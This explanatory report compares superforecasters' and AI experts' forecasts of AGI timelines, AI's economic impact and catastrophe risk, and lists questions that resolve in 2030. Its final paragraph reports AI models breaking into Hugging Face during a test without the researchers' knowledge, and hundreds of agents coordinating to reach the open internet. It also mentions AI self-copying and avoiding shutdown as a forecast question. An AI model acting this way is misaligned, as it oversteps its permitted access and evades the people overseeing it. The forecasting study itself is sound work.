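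LEAP's AGI question asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so like the XPT's question about Bostrom, it asks people to predict an opinion. After FRI published *Introducing LEAP*, readers found an error in how it had reported answers to another question that depended on panellists' future views, and FRI revised the post and the report.

A three-year difference in medians is small when the middle half of the experts' range runs from 2039 to 2065, so it is safer to say that the timeline gap has closed than that it has reversed. But other answers suggest that superforecasters have changed their views a lot. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

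The best evidence that forecasts have changed comes from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, nine months apart. The question asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the difference between them. A change in the panel's membership can't explain these increases, because the same people answered both times.

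On economic growth, the 2026 experts sound more like the 2022 superforecasters, who expected AGI this century without an upheaval. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

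Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the eighth wave, experts and superforecasters expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

### What the panel shows about risk

No study since the 2023 debate appears to have re-measured the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the probability of AI extinction. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and FRI asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about faster AI progress and its effects on society rather than extinction risk. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* (2026) describes "wide divergence" among forecasters who estimated AI risk for a *Lancet* commission, but does not compare superforecasters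 with AI experts.

LEAP did ask about AI catastrophe, in its ninth wave in May and June 2026, and its definition matches the XPT's, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article of September 2026, in Greek, reports both groups' medians:

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2026 | Experts, 2026 | Experts ÷ superforecasters, 2026 | Same ratio in 2022 |
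|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.88% | 2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2.1 | 5.6 |

The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' median for 2100 has fallen from almost six to about two, mostly because the experts' median fell from 12% to 5%. The superforecasters' median rose slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%. The experts' drop could be due entirely to the change in who counts as an expert, because the XPT's experts included many people from circles that had worried about AI for years, while LEAP's include many economists.

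Superforecasters now expect a milestone harder to reach than the XPT's advanced AI, and expect it earlier, but their estimate of the total danger this century has risen only slightly. Moving the date from 2060 to 2047 adds 13 years in which AI could do harm before 2100. If the danger were the same in each year, their 2.13% estimate would have risen to about 2.8%. Their estimate of the risk by 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, though estimates this small depend heavily on which round number forecasters choose. FRI has not said how many of the same superforecasters took part in both projects, so some of the stability could be due to chance.

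In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the risk under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold for a catastrophe, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

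The panellists believe that timing affects risk, by about a factor of five between the extremes. This doesn't mean that timing explains why the two groups differ. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when FRI asked them to assume rapid progress, insider.gr reports, so the experts' estimates remained about twice as high as the superforecasters'.

Superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the experts gave 62%. Because both groups expect such an event, it would do little to show which of them is right about catastrophe, which is a problem for Harford's hope that smaller losses will teach us about larger ones. Seeing how governments and companies respond might help more, because the panellists' explanations differ on this.

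Any extinction estimate for 2026 is a rough guess. Applying the 2022 ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk (18% for superforecasters, 25% for domain experts) to the 2026 catastrophe figures gives about 0.4% and 1.3%. This assumes that a new set of experts would agree with the old ones about how often a catastrophe ends in extinction, and there is no particular reason to think they would.

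### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. On AI, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the Bostrom question, the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computing research, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US GDP from software and information services. Others concern global temperature, hydrogen prices, carbon capture, solar and wind power, deaths in public health emergencies, and the use of nuclear weapons.

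Bostrom does not appear to have affirmed by late 2026 that AGI exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that the company's newest model might mark the start of the AGI era, but the question depends on Bostrom's opinion. The domain experts gave a 9% chance that he would affirm it by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The result will favour the domain experts by nine to one if he does, and the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91 if he doesn't.

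No one has publicly shown that a single system meets all four criteria for advanced AI. Current models would very probably pass the question-answering and programming tests. It is unclear whether they would pass the other two, a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play, and developers have little commercial reason to put one system through both. The criteria could therefore stay formally unmet for some time after a system is capable of meeting them.

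The crux questions from the 2023 debate also resolve by the end of 2030. One was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. LEAP's superforecasters put the chance of even a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at only 2.4%. Another was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge, and METR helped to document how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The incident shows some of the behaviour that the question is about, but it doesn't establish that models have all three abilities.
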